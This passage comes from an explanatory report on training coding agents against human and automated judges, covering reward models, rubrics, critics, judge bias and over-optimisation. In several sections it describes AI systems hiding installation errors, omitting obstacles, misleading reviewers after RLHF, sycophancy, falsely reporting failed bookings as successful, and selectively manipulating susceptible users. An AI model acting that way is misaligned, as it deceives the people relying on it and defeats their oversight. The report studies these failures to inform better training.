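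Suppose, using invented numbers, that an open failure is worth −5, a hidden failure is worth −10 because nobody knows to repair it, and skipping the installation is worth 0. A reviewer who sees an error message values the attempt at −5. A reviewer who sees no error message thinks there is a probability *p* that the agent hid a failure, and values the attempt at −10*p*. Hiding the error therefore scores higher than showing it whenever *p* is below one half. If a trusting reviewer's *p* is 0.2, a hidden failure scores −2 and an open one scores −5. In the researchers' own simulations of the installation example, the agent switched between hiding errors and installing openly exactly where the theory predicted.

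They also proved a more general result. Let *J* be the average true value of a policy's attempts and *J*_obs their average apparent value. Let *E*⁺ be the average amount by which the person overrates attempts, and *E*⁻ the average amount by which the person underrates them. It follows from these definitions that

*J*_obs = *J* + *E*⁺ − *E*⁻

When no policy both looks best and is best, the one that looks best has a higher *J*_obs and a lower *J* than the one that is best, so its *E*⁺ − *E*⁻ must be larger. The person must overrate the work of the policy that looks best more, which Lang and colleagues call *deceptive inflation*, or underrate it less even though the work is worse, which they call *overjustification*, or both.

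Overjustification is easier to overlook because it makes the reviewer better informed. The researchers compare it to a doctoral student using up a weekly meeting to prove how much work they did, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next. A maintainer who assumes that the agent skipped any test it doesn't mention could teach it to fill pull requests with test output. The maintainer would then know more about the testing but have to read much more to find the change.

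The problem would disappear if the reviewer reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how often this policy hides failures, because they would then discount silent logs by the right amount. A maintainer might come close to this with an agent that never changes. But training keeps changing the agent, so the maintainer's sense of how far to trust it is always somewhat out of date.

Removing the automated judge doesn't help either, because the result also covers DPO, which has no separate reward model. A more promising approach is to account for the reviewer's limited view in training. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations by giving the learner the correct model of what the reviewer believed. The learner found the best policy in three, though the researchers attribute one success to luck, while the standard method found it in none.

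In the fourth simulation, the feedback didn't contain enough information. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had arranged to discard errors, so developers can't learn from any number of comparisons how much the person would mind the difference. Developers also don't know what real reviewers believe about what they can't see. The researchers suggest combining many cheap partial reviews with a few expensive complete ones, or letting the reviewer question the policy. The second suggestion depends on the policy answering honestly, which is the same problem as in the vault example.

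The model also leaves out a common way agents can influence reviewers, which is by describing their own work. It assumes that what the person sees depends only on what happened, but a coding agent writes the description that the maintainer reads first. This gives the agent more control over the maintainer's beliefs than it would have if it could only discard error messages.

### Students that outdo their supervisors

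However, research on *weak-to-strong generalisation* suggests that models don't necessarily learn their supervisor's mistakes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned strong models on labels produced by weaker ones, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2 closed about half of the gap between the weak model's accuracy and the accuracy GPT-4 reached with correct labels. It closed nearly 80% when the training also rewarded it for confidence in its own answers, even where they contradicted the labels. Larger models trained on weak labels also agreed with fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did.

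A strong model already knows a lot about the subject before this training begins. Labels that are mostly right may be enough to show it which task to do, and the weak model's particular mistakes may be hard to reproduce. But the method worked much less well when the strong model had to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, as a reward model does. On that task, the method usually closed only about 10% of the gap.

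Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a formula for the improvement in a simplified setting:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The misfit is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the supervisor's labels after training. The student's error and the supervisor's error are their average squared differences from the truth. The proof assumes that the student can represent the truth and that any mixture of two answers it could learn is also one it could learn. If the supervisor's error is 0.10 and the misfit is 0.06, the student's error is at most 0.04. A student that reproduces every label has a misfit of zero and the same error as its supervisor.

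The disagreement therefore depends largely on how easily a model can learn the reviewer's mistakes. GPT-4 may have had trouble imitating GPT-2's errors, but Burns and colleagues warn that future models, trained on huge amounts of human writing, may imitate human errors much more easily. Their student models also only labelled examples that somebody else had chosen. A policy in reinforcement learning produces its own attempts, and when one contains a defect that the maintainer misses, training makes that kind of defect more likely, so even a rare mistake by the reviewer can make a defect common in the agent's work.

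Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, found that strong models trained by a weaker supervisor on two conflicting goals, such as being helpful and being harmless, sometimes gave up performance on one goal in return for more reward on the other. The models did this in areas where the supervisor lacked their knowledge. It happened more when the difference in ability was larger, though training through a model of intermediate ability reduced it somewhat. For a maintainer, the equivalent would be an agent that writes careful code only in the files the maintainer knows.

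### Testing the effect on human reviewers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people accept more wrong work from a model after it has trained on a proxy for human approval. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The study used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem.

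For the passages, the researchers trained one model against a judge trained on people's evaluations of such arguments, and another against a general judge trained on users' preferences between chatbot answers. There weren't enough human evaluations of programs to train a judge. People in a pilot study had run two or three simple tests on each program, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding a program if it passed the two simplest tests available. This reward matched people's verdicts almost as closely as the verdicts matched each other.

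Then 35 people with experience in reading and question answering spent up to three minutes judging each argument, and ten students with experience in Python spent up to ten minutes judging each program. They could earn more by judging correctly, and they didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

| Task | Judge used in training | Rise in approval (percentage points) | False acceptances before | False acceptances after |
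|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | Task-specific | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages | General | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The rate of false acceptances rose by 24.1 percentage points with the task-specific judge, 23.5 with the general judge and 18.3 for programs, while the outputs barely became more correct. Each rate comes from about 100 questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so sampling error alone could shift each rise by roughly 13 points either way.

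The reviewers took no less care with the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests. But its wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so the reviewers relied more on their tests, and some of these programs passed every test they wrote. In one example, the reviewers caught the mistake in the original model's program, which passed 58.3% of the full test suite, but missed the one in the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8%. On the passages, the trained model was better at inventing or selecting evidence for a wrong answer. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for correct work, false acceptances rose much less, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused most of the rise.

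### The missing passages

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500 before giving them to the model. According to GPT-4o, between 86% and 89% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The judge received none of the passage. Because the model usually lacked the information it needed and the judge couldn't check its answers, the model had little to learn except how to sound convincing. When they ran the original code, about 98% of the trained model's answers were the same letter.

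The researchers first reproduced the original pattern with the general judge, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave the whole passage to both the model and the judge, which required a newer model that could read longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering and changed the judge's instructions. With these changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

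In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but cut the passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the full text was essential for learning to answer, but changing the model and instructions was enough to stop the fall in accuracy. They attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing text, which this run doesn't support. They also count a run as reward hacking only if accuracy falls, although a model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays flat may still be learning to persuade.

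They didn't repeat the tests with human reviewers, so they have no new figures for false acceptances. They also didn't rerun the task-specific judge behind the 24.1-point rise, although it had the same missing passages. They didn't rerun the programming experiment either. The code had cut off about a third of the problems and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that are hard to read, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect in that experiment.

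Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the judges were part of the design. People with little time can't check a long article, so a judge that can't see the article imitates weak human supervision. They said they had never told the models to deceive anyone or directly rewarded them for it, and that common training software also cuts off long inputs. They accept that people may disagree about which deception counts as intended, but they stand by their claim.

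The reply is reasonable as a defence of an experiment about very weak supervision, but their paper presented the training as standard practice and didn't mention the missing passages. The people who evaluated the arguments had the passage, though only for three minutes, so the judge had less information than the reviewers it was supposed to imitate.

Nobody has refuted the finding that reviewers accepted more wrong answers and wrong programs from these trained models. But the passage experiments no longer show that ordinary training has this effect, because a competent developer would normally let the model read the text it has to answer questions about. They are better evidence of what happens when neither the agent nor the judge can see the information that determines whether the work is correct. A coding agent would be in a similar position if it couldn't open the file containing the bug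 and its judge read only the pull request description. The programming result is stronger evidence about normal training, although it involved only ten reviewers and an older seven-billion-parameter model.

In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), including Fluri, make a similar criticism of the wider field. They argue that many studies of deception and sycophancy read too much into models' behaviour because the concepts are vague, the datasets are fragile, and too few experiments isolate causes.

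### Training on users' approval

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that rewarding human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback. Unlike paid evaluators, users aren't told to look for errors, and they may prefer an answer because it agrees with them. *Sycophancy* is researchers' term for a model's tendency to flatter people or agree with them at the expense of accuracy.

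OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because it had become too sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update had done well in OpenAI's usual tests, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release was specifically for sycophancy.

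The company gave this explanation after the fact, and the update changed several things at once, so we can't tell from it how much the ratings contributed. But the case shows how hard it is to detect the problem by collecting more approval data. Trial users' approval counted in favour of releasing the update, even though people's tendency to approve of agreement was part of the problem.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of feedback in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used KTO to train models on ratings from users simulated by another language model. In a booking task, the model learned to claim that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. As with the hidden installation error, the user believes the claim, gives a good rating and discovers the truth only later.

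The models also learned to recognise and manipulate susceptible users while behaving well with everyone else, even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible. Suppose manipulation raises a susceptible user's rating by 0.5 and lowers anyone else's by the same amount. Manipulating everyone would lower the average rating by 0.48. Manipulating only the susceptible 2% would raise it slightly, by 0.01, because no other user's rating would fall. An agent that works with fifty maintainers could similarly learn which one never opens the test files.

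Mixing in ordinary safety training, or using another model to filter out manipulative answers, helped in some cases, but in others the manipulation became subtler. The experiment used simulated users, who may reward manipulation more consistently than real people would, so it is better evidence of what training can produce than of how much manipulation to expect in a real product.

### Obstacles that the agent doesn't mention

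A coding agent could also hide a problem without discarding error messages, by not mentioning it. Suppose it can't find a file it needs, does what it can without the file, and leaves this out of the pull request description. A maintainer who doesn't know the file is missing has no reason to mark the work down, so training could reward the omission much as it rewards the hidden installation error in the example from Lang and colleagues.

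The omission alone wouldn't show that training had taught the agent to make its work look successful. The agent might instead have been rewarded for short descriptions, or might not have recognised that the missing file mattered. If it reported such obstacles when told to, a lack of ability would be less likely, but the developer still couldn't tell whether the agent had learned to make its work look successful or just to keep its descriptions short.

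A developer can make this omission less rewarding without knowing its cause. The log of a coding agent's commands normally records a failed attempt to open a file. If the maintainer sees that record next to the agent's description, leaving out the obstacle no longer makes the work look better. Like the white lines that OpenAI added for the robot hand, this fix requires the developer to know what the reviewer is failing to see.

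## Building an automated judge from a reviewer's verdicts

A maintainer rarely has time to read all 64 turns of an agent's attempt, so they can easily miss an obstacle that appears only in the log. An automated judge can read the log of every attempt, including thousands that the maintainer will never see. The developer can build such a judge from far fewer verdicts in three main ways: fitting a reward model to comparisons, giving a language model a written rubric, or fine-tuning a language model on the verdicts and the reasons for them.

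### A reward model fitted to comparisons

Suppose the maintainer has looked at several hundred pairs of attempts, each pair at the same bug, and chosen the one they would rather merge. The developer takes a language model and replaces its last layer, which normally predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single score *r*. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for ranking things from the results of paired comparisons, converts two scores into a probability:

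*P*(A preferred to B) = *S*(*r*_A − *r*_B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

*S* is the same logistic function that KTO uses. Suppose the model gives a score of 2 to the date fix that checks for an empty field and 1 to the one that catches every error. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that the maintainer will prefer the first fix 73% of the time. A difference of 2 would raise the prediction to 88%.

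Training reduces −log *P*, where *P* is the probability the model gave to the maintainer's choice. If the maintainer chooses the first fix, this loss is 0.31. If they choose the second, it is 1.31, and the training algorithm changes the scores by almost three times as much. Over many comparisons, the model learns to give higher scores to whatever distinguishes the attempts the maintainer chose.

Only the differences between scores matter. Adding 5 to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, so a high score doesn't mean that the maintainer would merge the work. If the verdicts are merges and refusals rather than comparisons, the developer can fit *P*(accept) = *S*(*r*), where a score of 0 means a 50% chance of a merge. Bradley-Terry also assumes that all attempts lie on one scale. If the maintainer prefers A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the model must predict a preference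 for A over C 88% of the time, even if A and C differ in some way that matters only when the maintainer sees them together.

A reward model gives no reasons, so it is hard to tell whether a high score comes from the code or from a confident description. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 1,147 pairs of answers from existing collections of human preferences. It kept only difficult pairs, such as those where the worse answer was better formatted, more confident or at least one and a half times as long. Two Bradley-Terry reward models chose the better answer about 47% of the time, slightly below chance. The models would have done better on ordinary pairs, but an agent in training can produce many answers that are misleading in these ways.

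### A language model with a rubric

A rubric turns the maintainer's reasons into questions. If the maintainer wrote "This hides malformed dates. Check for an empty field.", the developer could ask whether the program still reports a malformed date and whether it accepts an empty field without crashing. The developer then gives a language model the questions, the bug report and the pull request, and the model answers each question yes or no. This requires no training. The maintainer can also read the rubric and add missing questions, which nobody can do with the weights of a reward model.

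A rubric states the reviewer's standard, but a judge still has to apply it. To answer the first question, for example, the judge has to work out what the error handler does with a malformed date. If the rubric has six questions and the judge answers each correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, it will get all six right for only 74% of pull requests.

A judge can also answer the questions correctly and still reach the wrong verdict. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the rubric required a complete piece of code that the user could paste in. The judge marked one answer as failing this requirement but still chose it because its explanation was better. In another example, the judge counted how many items each answer satisfied, although some were essential. Zhang and colleagues suggest separating hard requirements from soft ones. For the date bug, a change that hides malformed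 dates could score 0 no matter how many other questions it passes.

The research group Epoch AI uses rubrics to grade models on its own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye report that the best models met 65% of the rubric items that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. For every task, Epoch would have rejected the models' work or sent it back for revision. A reward equal to the share of items met would still have given this work 0.65 out of 1.

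### Expert-written and model-written rubrics

Writing rubrics takes time, so developers often ask a model to write them. Zhang and colleagues measured how much less accurate this makes the judge. For each task, two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria from the instruction alone, without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. The researchers then kept the judge the same and changed only the rubric.

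| Judge | No rubric | Rubric written by the judge | Rubric written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The human rubrics improved accuracy by 22 to 28 percentage points over the judges' own rubrics in all seven models tested. On coding tasks, Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy rose from 59.0% to 88.2%. More computation didn't help much. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8% when it sampled 32 rubrics instead of 4. By contrast, Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with just two criteria from each human rubric.

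Depending on the method, the models' rubrics included between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of the models' criteria matched nothing in the human rubric. For example, one user asked for code that would convert every possible SQL query to another format, which isn't feasible. The human rubric rewarded acknowledging this and handling a clearly defined subset. The model's rubric rewarded using particular software libraries and covering every query, so the judge preferred an answer that falsely claimed to handle everything.

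The gap is probably smaller on ordinary work, because Zhang and colleagues selected pairs that tend to mislead judges. Newer methods also write better rubrics. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) has a model draft several rubrics, keep the one that best separates sample answers, add criteria for flaws it overlooked, and remove shallow ones. The resulting scores matched those from expert rubrics 9% better than the best competing method's did. A model trained with these rubrics also performed 4.5% better on health questions than one trained with a competitor's. Both comparisons are with other automatic methods, so they don't show how much of the gap to human rubrics remains.

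A maintainer would struggle to write a separate rubric for every bug in a large training set, but doing so might still take less time than giving verdicts. At five minutes each, rubrics for 500 bugs would take about 42 hours. Reviewing eight attempts at each bug, at ten minutes per review, would take 667 hours, and the next round of training would need new reviews. One general rubric for the whole project would be even quicker to write, but *RubricRAG* (2026) finds that human-written rubrics for individual queries help judges more than coarser ones. It also finds that models write better rubrics when they can see existing ones for similar queries. The maintainer could therefore write rubrics for a few dozen varied bugs and let a model adapt them to the rest.

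### A language model fine-tuned on verdicts and reasons

A developer can also fine-tune a language model on examples that each contain a bug report and a pull request, followed by the maintainer's reason and then the verdict. The model then writes a reason and a verdict for new work, and the probability it gives to "accept" can serve as the reward. This judge can pick up preferences that the maintainer never put into a rubric. If the maintainer's written reasons aren't the real ones, it can also learn to repeat them.

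A judge trained on only a few hundred examples may memorise particular bugs. The developer should keep some verdicts for testing and put all attempts at the same bug in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, the judge could do well on the test by recognising a bug whose correct fix was in its training data.

General training in judging doesn't replace knowledge of what the reviewer wants. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a fine-tuned judge based on the 20-billion-parameter version of the open model GPT-OSS scored 54.5%. The 120-billion-parameter version, without that fine-tuning, scored 52.0% on its own and 84.7% with the human rubrics. A developer can also combine the two methods by fine-tuning a model to apply a rubric. *RubriX* (2026) describes such a judge, which chooses a level for each criterion without writing text. This makes it fast but leaves no reasons for the maintainer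 to check. Its test labels come from groups such as physicians and practising lawyers, so the results measure agreement with a profession more than with one reviewer.

### The OpenHands critic

In real use, most of an agent's work never receives a verdict. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a judge, which they call a critic, from records of people using the open-source coding agent OpenHands. They split 38,241 conversations into 151,837 segments, each running from a user's request to when the agent declared that it had finished.

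The researchers used two outcomes as labels. The first was whether someone merged the pull request that a segment contributed to, which they knew for 9,750 segments, or 6%. Every segment linked to the same pull request got the same label, even if the user had later replaced its code. The second was *code survival*, the share of the lines written in a segment that remained in the final merged change:

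survival = surviving lines / lines written

If the agent wrote 40 lines for the date bug and the maintainer replaced 10 of them, an error handler, before merging, survival would be 0.75 and the merge label would be 1. Code survival gives credit to individual segments more fairly, but the researchers could calculate it only when they could trace a saved change to a segment, which left 5,349 labelled segments, or 4%. Code survival also measures only whether code lasted until the merge, so code with a defect that nobody noticed counts as a success.

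To learn from the other segments, the researchers defined 24 features. Thirteen describe problems in the agent's behaviour, such as misunderstanding the request, skipping tests or repeating a failed action. Nine describe the user's next message, such as a correction, a complaint or a request to undo the work. The other two describe infrastructure failures. Experts revised an initial list of features generated by models, and OpenAI's o3 model then labelled every segment without information about whether anyone had merged the code. The researchers didn't check these labels against human labels.

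The features predicted benchmark results much better than real outcomes. On SWE-bench, success was 21 percentage points lower when o3 found that the agent had tested its work too little. In real use, the difference was only 1 point and could have been chance. Agents that repeated the same failed action were 20 points less likely to succeed on SWE-bench but 6 points more likely to succeed in real use. Getting stuck is unlikely to improve code, so perhaps users put more effort into rescuing those tasks, in which case the outcome partly measures the user's work. The clearest warning sign in real use was a request to undo something, with a success rate 13 points lower.

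The critic is a four-billion-parameter language model with extra outputs for success and the features. It takes about 1 second per segment, compared with 17 for o3. It can read up to 64,000 tokens, and the researchers cut off the beginning of longer segments. More than a tenth of the segments exceeded this limit, so the critic may have judged some of them without the user's request.

### How well the critic predicted outcomes

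Wang and colleagues report AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a judge gives a higher score to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge has an AUC of 1, and random scoring gives 0.5. For the 148 SWE-bench tasks where some attempts passed and others failed, the table also shows how often the attempt a critic ranked highest, among eight by two Claude models, passed the tests.

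| What the critic learned from | AUC on real outcomes | Success of the chosen attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks only | 0.48 for merges, 0.45 for survival | 45.6% |
| Merges | 0.64 | 57.1% |
| Merges and features | 0.58 | 72.1% |
| Survival | 0.65 | 63.6% |
| Survival and features, counting only full survival as success | 0.69 | 73.8% |
| Survival and features, counting at least half as success | 0.54 | 72.1% |
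| Survival and features, predicting the exact share | 0.51 | 45.6% |
| Random choice | 0.50 | 57.9% |

The critics trained only on benchmarks did no better than chance at predicting real outcomes, so a judge that has learned to predict test results can't simply stand in for a maintainer. This failure is visible in the AUC but not in F1, the measure used for the models that predicted merges from metadata. People merged about 75% of the test segments, so a critic that accepts everything would have an F1 of about 0.86. The benchmark-trained critic had an F1 of 0.85 and the best merge critic 0.86.

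Even the best AUC, 0.69, is modest. With about 1,000 labelled test segments, its margin of error is roughly ±0.03, so its lead over 0.65 is uncertain. The researchers conclude that survival is a better training signal than merges because its AUC was 0.69 rather than 0.58, but they tested each critic on the kind of label it had learned to predict, and without the 24 features the AUCs were 0.65 and 0.64. The way they converted survival into a label made much more difference, since counting half-surviving code as a success lowered the AUC from 0.69 to 0.54.

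The features helped more with choosing among attempts. Adding them to the best survival critic raised the success rate of its chosen attempts from 63.6% to 73.8%. Over all 500 tasks, the critic's gain over random choice was less than 5 points, because on most tasks the eight attempts had all passed or all failed. The features also helped the critic work with different agents. When choosing among four attempts, the critic trained on survival alone beat random choice by 7.0 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but was 8.1 points worse than random for Claude Opus 4.5. With the features, it beat random choice by 3.9 points for Sonnet and 2.6 points for Opus. A judge trained on a maintainer's verdicts on one agent may therefore fail when the developer switches to another.

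### Fine-tuning on real outcomes or the critic's choices

Wang and colleagues also compared the direct route with the indirect one in a small experiment. They fine-tuned the same coding model on three sets of 3,673 segments: segments whose code had survived completely, the critic's highest-rated segments, and random segments. They then counted how many of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks each model solved.

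| Training data | Tasks solved | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 233 | 46.6% |
| Random segments | 231 | 46.2% |
| Chosen by the critic | 239 | 47.8% |
| Chosen by actual survival | 252 | 50.4% |

We would expect this order if a judge loses some of the information in the real outcomes. But the standard error of a success rate *p* on *n* tasks is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is about 2.2 percentage points for each of these results. The last two rates differ by 2.6 points. If we treat them as independent, the standard error of that difference is 3.2 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from about −4 to +9 points. We therefore can't clearly distinguish these two rates, or 50.4% from the original model's 46.6%.

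The two models attempted the same tasks, so comparing their results task by task could be more precise. One model solved 13 more tasks than the other, and this difference would be statistically significant if their results differed on at most about 44 tasks. Wang and colleagues report only totals, so we can't tell whether it is. They also trained each model only once, and another run on the same data could have given a different result.

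Using equal amounts of data also removed the critic's main advantage, because it could have selected 20,000 segments from the whole collection, while only 3,673 had full survival. The experiment doesn't show whether more data of lower quality would have closed the gap. It also doesn't show which model a maintainer would prefer, because it used unit tests to determine what counted as solved.

### Biases of language-model judges

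Language models can favour an answer because it comes first, because it is longer or because the same model wrote it. A developer can deal with the effect of order by asking for each verdict twice, with the answers swapped the second time. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, does this and then measures length bias by comparing the judge with people. If maintainers prefer the longer of two descriptions 55% of the time and the judge prefers it 65%, the judge's bias is 10 percentage points. This comparison allows for cases where the longer description is better, but it doesn't reveal whether the maintainers themselves favour length too much.

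*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to overrate work by its own model. A judge may also rate that work highly because it is good, so researchers have to separate the two causes. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, takes each answer's average rank from outside judges and subtracts the rank its own model gave it. If the outside judges rank an answer third on average and its own model ranks it first, the difference is 2. If a model's answers are simply good, the outside judges rank them highly too, so there is no difference.

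Self-preference varies a lot between models. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) finds that 8 of 20 models favoured their own output, 9 marked it down and 3 showed almost no bias. Of the three judges in *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, only Google's showed a clear preference for its own company's models once the researchers had controlled for quality, and the effect on the final scores was tiny. M-GATE's method compares judges with each other, so it can't detect a preference that all three share, such as one for phrasing typical of language models.

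Rubrics and reasoning don't reliably remove a judge's bias towards its own outputs. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) finds the bias even when judges score against explicit criteria, and finds more of it for longer outputs on a health benchmark and a coding benchmark. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) also finds it in two models trained to reason before answering. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) reduces it by changing the wording so that the judge is less likely to recognise its own text. Rewording can't remove the bias completely, because a judge that made a mistake in its own answer may still accept the mistake when that answer is reworded.

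Automated judges can also be less accurate than people on open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), METR had models score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people.

Self-preference does the most harm when the judge compares an agent's attempt with a person's. If the agent and the judge come from the same model, the judge could score the agent's error handler above the maintainer's correction. When all the attempts come from the same agent, self-preference has no effect on training methods that compare them if it raises every score equally. It matters if it raises some scores more than others, for example because the comments in those attempts sound more like the judge's own writing.

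A developer can test an automated judge for these biases much more easily than they can test a maintainer, who gets tired and remembers the last version. *Do LLMs have opinions about other LLMs* describes an experiment in which a model decides whether to merge a piece of code or test it further, and only the name of the agent that supposedly wrote the code changes. The developer could likewise keep a fix the same and vary the length of its description. At the OpenHands critic's speed, 1,000 scores would take less than 20 minutes.

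### Measuring agreement with the reviewer

The simplest way to measure a judge is to count how often it gives the same verdict as the reviewer on work it hasn't seen. This can mislead when most of the work gets the same verdict. In *TraceDance* (2026), a system for building tests from records of real agent use, two people and a panel of three models graded 84 outputs. The panel agreed with the people on 81.0% of pass-or-fail verdicts, about as often as the people agreed with each other. But the panel passed only 60.7% of the work that people passed, and only 44.7% of its passes matched a human pass.

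From these percentages we can reconstruct the counts for the 168 comparisons between the panel and a person.

| | Person passed | Person failed |
|---|---|---|
| Panel passed | 17 | 21 |
| Panel failed | 11 | 119 |

A judge that failed everything would have agreed with the people 83% of the time, more often than the panel did. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.40 for the panel. *RubricEval* (2026) reports a similar raw agreement of 85.0% between people and an automatic labelling method, but a higher kappa of 0.70, because the two verdicts were closer to equally common.

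The counts also give the panel's equivalents of *a* and *b*, measured against people's verdicts instead of the standard. The panel passed 61% of the work that people passed and 15% of the work that they failed. Its verdicts provide useful information, but if a developer fine-tuned an agent only on work that the panel had passed, more than half of the training data would be work that a person had failed.

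Whether a given level of agreement is good depends on how consistent the reviewer is. Suppose the maintainer reviews the same 200 pull requests twice and gives the same verdict both times on 82% of them, the judge agrees with the first verdict on 78%, and everyone accepts about half. The developer could then report:

| | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with maintainer | 78% | 0.56 |
| Maintainer with their own earlier verdict | 82% | 0.64 |

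With 200 pull requests, each percentage has a margin of error of 5 to 6 points, so this judge might predict the maintainer's verdict as well as the maintainer's own second look does. If the maintainer were 98% consistent, a judge that scored 78% would be missing a lot that it could have learned.

The maintainer's consistency is not an upper limit for the judge, because two noisy verdicts can differ more often than one noisy verdict differs from a steady judge. Suppose the maintainer has a 10% chance of a slip on every pull request. The two verdicts match if there is no slip or a slip both times, which happens with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A judge that always gave the maintainer's usual verdict would agree with them 90% of the time. If the maintainer is instead completely consistent on 64% of pull requests and decides the rest by the equivalent of a coin toss, their consistency is also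 82%, but no judge can expect to do better than 82%. In general, if *s* is the maintainer's consistency and their two verdicts are independent, the best possible agreement lies between *s* and

(1 + √(2*s* − 1)) / 2

The developer should also calculate agreement separately for different agents, long and short descriptions, and easy and difficult bugs. A judge could reach 78% agreement overall by judging nearly all the obvious failures correctly and guessing on the rest. An agent that no longer makes obvious mistakes would get almost random rewards from that judge.

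Even perfect agreement would show only that the judge reproduces the maintainer's verdicts, including the mistaken ones. The developer can test the judge against the standard itself by using the pull requests of known quality planted in the maintainer's queue. If the judge does well on those, lower agreement with the maintainer may be a good sign. Anthropic's command classifier agreed with its human testers on less than a quarter of the dangerous commands because it blocked many that they had approved.

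## What training against an automated judge does to an agent

An automated judge can closely match the maintainer's verdicts on existing pull requests and still be a poor guide for training, because training changes the pull requests the agent writes. *Over-optimisation* means continuing to train after quality by the standard has begun to fall, while the judge's score is still rising.

### How score and quality come apart

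Suppose the judge's score is the true quality of an attempt plus a random error, where quality and error are independent and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The agent makes eight attempts at the date bug, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This is called best-of-*n* selection, here with *n* = 8. On average, the winner's score is 2.0 above the mean, but its true quality is only 1.0 above the mean. The other half of the gain is error, because an error in an attempt's favour raises its score as much as an equal improvement in quality. A perfect judge would have picked an attempt with a true quality 1.4 above the mean, on average.

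Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. If an attempt's score is *s* above the mean, its expected quality above the mean is

*s* × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

In this model, quality keeps rising with the score. With 64 attempts instead of eight, the winner's quality would be 1.7 above the mean. Errors of this kind make the judge's scores too high, but they never make further selection harmful.

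Rare, very large errors can do more damage. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 triggers a fault in the judge that adds 1,000 points, whatever the quality of the code. Eight attempts will seldom include one, but 10,000 almost certainly will, and it will win despite being of average quality, so the gain from selection is lost. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this for *heavy-tailed* errors, whose extreme values are much more common than a bell curve allows. If the developer keeps only attempts above some score and keeps raising that score, the average quality of the remaining attempts returns to that of unselected work. It can't go lower while errors are independent of quality, because better attempts are always at least as likely to pass.

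Quality can fall below its starting level only if the judge's errors favour bad work. This can happen when the agent starts producing outputs unlike those the judge learned from. Suppose the pull requests the maintainer reviewed each added at most ten tests, and those with more tests were usually better. A judge that gives more points for more tests would be right about nearly all of them. If training then leads the agent to add 300 almost identical tests, the judge may give the change its highest score yet, although the maintainer would reject it. Gao and colleagues use answer length as a similar example. They think failures on unfamiliar outputs caused most of the falls in quality they observed.

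### The curves

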